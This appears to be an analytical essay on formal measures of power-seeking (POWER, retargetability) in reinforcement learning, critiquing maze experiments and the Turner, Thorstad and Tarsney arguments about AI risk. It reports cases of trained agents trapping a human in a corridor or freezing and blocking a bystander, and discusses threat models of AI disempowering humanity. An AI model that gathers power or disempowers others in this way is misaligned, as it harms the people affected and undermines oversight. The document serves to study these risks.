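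How abrupt the change looks also depends on the choice of axis. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the typical horizon grows from 10 steps to 100, so an effect that builds over tens of steps will look sudden on a plot against γ. A true jump is unlikely with continuous rewards, because blocking becomes worthwhile at different discount rates for different reward functions. The average over reward functions can therefore rise steeply without jumping.

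### How much weight the correlations can bear

Each coefficient weights every joint state equally, including states the agents would rarely or never enter. A few extreme points can also shift it considerably. Harris and simonsdsuo attribute the change from −0.32 to −0.45 to the blocking option, but they don't report recalculating the coefficient without the states at the top left, which would be a simple check.

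The training order favours the AI. The human has never met an opponent that blocks exits, so it has no reason to stay out of the corridor. If it could learn from being trapped, it might avoid the corridor, and the AI's advantage there could shrink. The random policy in step 1 matters too. In early tests, Harris and simonsdsuo found that the human usually coped worse with the AI when the human had trained against a deterministic AI instead of a random one. This suggests that the four coefficients would change with a different starting policy, though they don't publish those results either.

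Results at two discount rates are weak evidence for a claim about horizons. The no-overlap rule raises the correlation at 0.1 and lowers it at 0.99, so its effect must cross zero somewhere in between, but we can't tell where or how many times. Gladstone AI's POWERplay could compute the correlations at intermediate discount rates.

All four numbers also come from one maze. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. The corridor result is a good existence proof that a farsighted agent with unrelated goals can gain by trapping another, but it doesn't show how often mazes make this possible.

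In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested many more layouts with a different measure. They generated 400 five-by-five grids, each with a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander. They measured the bystander's empowerment as the information that its actions carry about the state three steps later. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective.

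The assistant blocked the bystander there as well. In one layout it stood on the bystander's goal, and in another it pushed boxes together to form a bottleneck and stood in it. But how often it disempowered the bystander depended heavily on its objective. When the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts if it was trained to infer and serve the user's goal, and in 27% if it was trained to maximise the user's empowerment. The maze doesn't show this variation because its AI always has a random reward function.

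The maze experiment doesn't compare the optimised AI with one that moves at random. Its correlations compare starting positions under the same optimised AI, so they don't measure how much POWER the human loses because the AI is optimised. For γ near 0 with overlap allowed, the human loses none, although the correlation is about −0.5. Running step 3 with the AI still moving at random, then subtracting the human's POWER under the optimised AI, would measure the loss directly.

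Turner and colleagues conjectured that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents. The corridor is an example of this kind of behaviour. Thorstad objects that an agent can want to be well placed to reach its goals without wanting anything that disempowers people, since its goals might include benefiting them. The maze excludes such goals because the two reward functions are drawn independently. On the three-by-three grid, independent rewards gave a POWER correlation of about −0.5, and giving the agents identical rewards in about a fifth of the draws raised it to zero.

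## An agent that cannot find its best actions

In the two-agent maze, the human's POWER was the average value of a policy that was no longer optimal. Every other POWER value so far assumed an agent that always finds its best action. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues point out that this assumption can give odd results. For example, some policy leads a person to choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win the lottery.

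### Two outcomes behind two actions

Their example has an agent with 10^(10^10) actions (1 followed by ten billion zeros). From the start state, half the actions lead to a state we'll call left and the other half to a state we'll call right. At left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. At right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

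Ordinary POWER depends only on which states the actions lead to, not on how many actions lead to each one. At Left, the agent can choose the better of two terminal states, so Left's POWER is 2/3. At Right, it can choose the best of three, so Right's POWER is 3/4, the same as if Right had only three actions.

An agent that has to learn by trying actions will soon find both outcomes at left and the common one at right, but it will almost certainly never find the other two.

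To describe such an agent, Turner and colleagues introduce a function called pol. It takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. POWER relative to pol replaces the optimal value V* with the value of that policy:

POWER_pol(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_pol(s, γ) − R(s)]

The average now covers any randomness in the policy as well as the random reward functions. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

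With uniform rewards, the agent's knowledge changes the values as follows. The figures for left and right hold at every γ, and the last two columns are limits as γ approaches 1.

| What the agent can do | POWER of left | POWER of right | POWER of start | Share of reward functions for which it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, by chance |
| Can reach three end states | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
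| Can reach all five | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 2/5 |

An agent that acts at random ignores its rewards, so its average reward is 1/2 at each state it visits. A farsighted agent at start gets the best of three reward draws if it knows three end states, and the best of five if it knows five. Two of the known end states lie to the left, out of three in the middle row and five in the last row.

The power-seeking action is therefore to go left when the agent knows three of the five end states, but to go right once it knows all five.

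The discount rate determines how much this knowledge raises the agent's POWER at start. A myopic agent there cares only about the rewards of left and right themselves, so its POWER is 2/3 whether or not it knows about the two hidden actions. For a farsighted agent, knowing about them adds 1/12.

### How much the agent has to try

An agent that finds only one of the hidden actions can choose between two end states at right, and the branches have equal POWER. It needs to find both actions for right to have more POWER.

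Suppose the agent has tried a fraction p of the actions at right. It has found both hidden ones with probability of about p², exactly one with probability 2p(1−p), and neither with probability (1−p)². Averaged over its luck, the POWER of right is

(1−p)² × 1/2 + 2p(1−p) × 2/3 + p² × 3/4 = 1/2 + p/3 − p²/12

This equals the 2/3 for left when p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. With 100 actions, the agent would have to try 59 of them. With 10^(10^10) actions, a machine that tried a trillion per second for the age of the universe would get through about 10³⁰ of them, so p would be zero to billions of decimal places.

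Pol describes what the agent knows at one moment, so POWER_pol does not count anything the agent might discover by continuing to experiment after it arrives at right.

### Sampling with a learned policy

Only one step of the sampling procedure for the three-by-three grid has to change. Value iteration found the best plan and its value together, and these now become separate jobs:

1. Give the agent the sampled reward function and let it produce a policy, by training or by whatever limited planning it does.
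2. Work out what that policy collects in the real environment, using the same sweeps as before but with the state the policy moves to in place of the best next state. If the policy or the environment is random, use the average over the possible next states.

The program then subtracts the current reward, rescales and averages as before.

Evaluating the agent's plan must not rely on the agent's own value estimates, which can be badly wrong even when the plan is good. On the three-by-three grid at γ = 0.99, stopping value iteration after 100 sweeps made every estimate far too low, but an agent following the resulting plan would still have a POWER of about 0.90.

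Training makes the calculation take much longer. The earlier limit on the standard error still applies, and training a new agent for every draw also averages out random variation between training runs. But if one run takes an hour, 10,000 runs take more than a year on a single machine. With 100 runs, the standard error could be as high as 0.05, which is larger than nearly all the differences on the farsighted maps. An agent that takes its reward function as an input needs only one training run, but then the result depends on how well that run went.

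### Reading the new map

Some of the earlier checks no longer work. POWER_pol can fall below 1/2 if the agent responds to rewards in the wrong way. For example, an agent that always chose the worse outcome at left would have a POWER_pol of 1/3 there. On the earlier maps, a value below 1/2 meant there was a bug, but here it can be correct for an agent that would do better to ignore its rewards.

The POWER of neighbouring cells can also differ by more than 1−γ. One example is a corridor of three cells with γ = 0.99, where the agent can stay in place. The agent sees only the rewards within one step and moves to the cell with the highest. From the middle it sees all three, so its POWER is 0.75. From an end, it mistakenly stays where it is when the middle cell has the lowest reward and the far cell the highest. This happens for one reward function in six, and the agent then loses an average of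 1/4 of a unit of reward per step, so the end cell's POWER is about 0.71.

This gap stays at about 0.04 whatever the discount factor γ, whereas an optimal agent's gap would vanish as γ approached 1. The farsighted maps of the open grid and the maze are nearly uniform only because the agent can find its way to the best cell.

A state can have a low value on the new map because even an optimal agent would get little reward from there, or because this agent acts suboptimally. Subtracting the value from the state's ordinary POWER separates the two causes, because the difference is the reward per step that the agent loses by not acting optimally. For the agent that knows three end states, this loss is 0 at left and 1/4 at right.

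An ordinary POWER plot depends only on the environment, the reward distribution and γ, so it is the same for a trained system that can barely move and one that plays perfectly.

### Replacing optimality with a weaker condition

Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that learned policies are rarely optimal, but expected their main conclusions to carry over. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a version of those conclusions that doesn't assume optimal policies.

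A decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B, if some fixed rearrangement of the setting turns every case where the procedure favours A into one where it favours B. Then, for any setting, at least as many of its rearrangements favour B as favour A, by the same pairing argument as in the 2021 paper. If n different rearrangements do this and no two ever produce the same result, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

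In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the cherry's or the apple's makes a reward maximiser survive. So at least twice as many rearrangements of the rewards lead to survival as to death. The theorem also covers procedures that don't maximise anything, such as one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses death whatever its setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

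The theorem also applies to the agent with hidden actions when γ is close to 1. Suppose the agent knows three end states, two on the left and one on the right, and the one on the right has the highest reward. Swapping that reward with either of the two on the left makes the agent go left, so it goes left under at least twice as many rearrangements of the rewards as it goes right. Once the agent knows all five end states, it goes right under most rearrangements.

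This example is a problem for the title of Turner and Tadepalli's paper, "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power". The paper still counts a policy as power-seeking if it leads to states with high average optimal value, and right has more of that than left. An agent that knows three end states is retargetable, yet it usually goes left, where it has less power in this sense. The only power it tends to seek is POWER_pol.

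Something similar happens in Turner and Tadepalli's larger example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They consider rewards for the items the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward function, so changing the reward cannot send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for games like this one, probably explores well enough to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable in general, but label this as speculation.

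The theorem compares numbers of settings. It doesn't give a POWER value for any state, so it can't replace the sampling procedure.

### Reward and the goals of a trained agent

Dropping the assumption that an agent acts optimally still leaves open whether a trained agent pursues its reward at all. In a 2023 note disowning the waiting-game post as irrelevant to alignment, Turner told readers to absorb the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* before relying on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

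Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it during an agent's training. The trained agent need not represent reward or want more of it. For example, an agent might be able to seize the button that delivers its reward, but it has no particular motive to do so if training never reinforced thoughts about seizing it.

Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms converge to an optimal policy, but only under certain conditions. Among other things, standard trial-and-error methods must try every action in every state over and over. An agent with 10^(10^10) actions can't do that, and neither can a person who avoids an addictive drug because they foresee its effects.

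This matters for POWER_pol because the program uses the sampled reward function both to train the agent and to score it. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. This agent has little power when scored by chests opened, but may have a great deal when scored by keys. POWER_pol for a trained system therefore measures how reliably training on a reward function produces behaviour that scores well on it, which is useful but different from the system's ability to achieve whatever goals it ended up with.

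Turner and Tadepalli concede in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals. They speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals, in which case trained agents could still be retargetable. Thorstad objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that this speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument.

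### From POWER to predictions

In a wider critique of using the theorems to draw conclusions about AI risk, Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

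The step from the first claim to the second is less of a problem inside the model than this example suggests, because a reward function includes everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, and optimality probability already measures what optimal agents do. The critique is strongest against the third claim. Neither POWER nor optimality probability distinguishes keeping an extra option available from taking over a country, unless the states and rewards encode that difference.

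Thorstad also asks what it means for most permutations of a reward function to favour an action. The agent has one reward function and never consults the others, so the count can't affect its behaviour. An outside observer can learn something from the count only if the designers could easily have produced one of the other permutations instead. Suppose an agent can help, insult, mug or murder an old lady. Helping is best under only a quarter of the permutations of the true moral values, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her.

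The same applies to a POWER plot with uniform independent rewards, which suits an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals. An observer who knows something about how the designers chose the rewards, or how training went, should sample rewards from a different distribution. Thorstad also raises a version of the objection based on state representation. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad expects many of these points to apply to later theorems that extend the 2021 results.

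Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the first claim without relying on discounted rewards. It concludes that power is more useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. But its measure of power still assumes that the agent picks the best available strategy, and Tarsney doubts the argument that sufficiently optimised agents must do so. If only one action among 10^(10^10) led to near-absolute power, the measure would count that power in full, even though a real agent would be unlikely to find the action.
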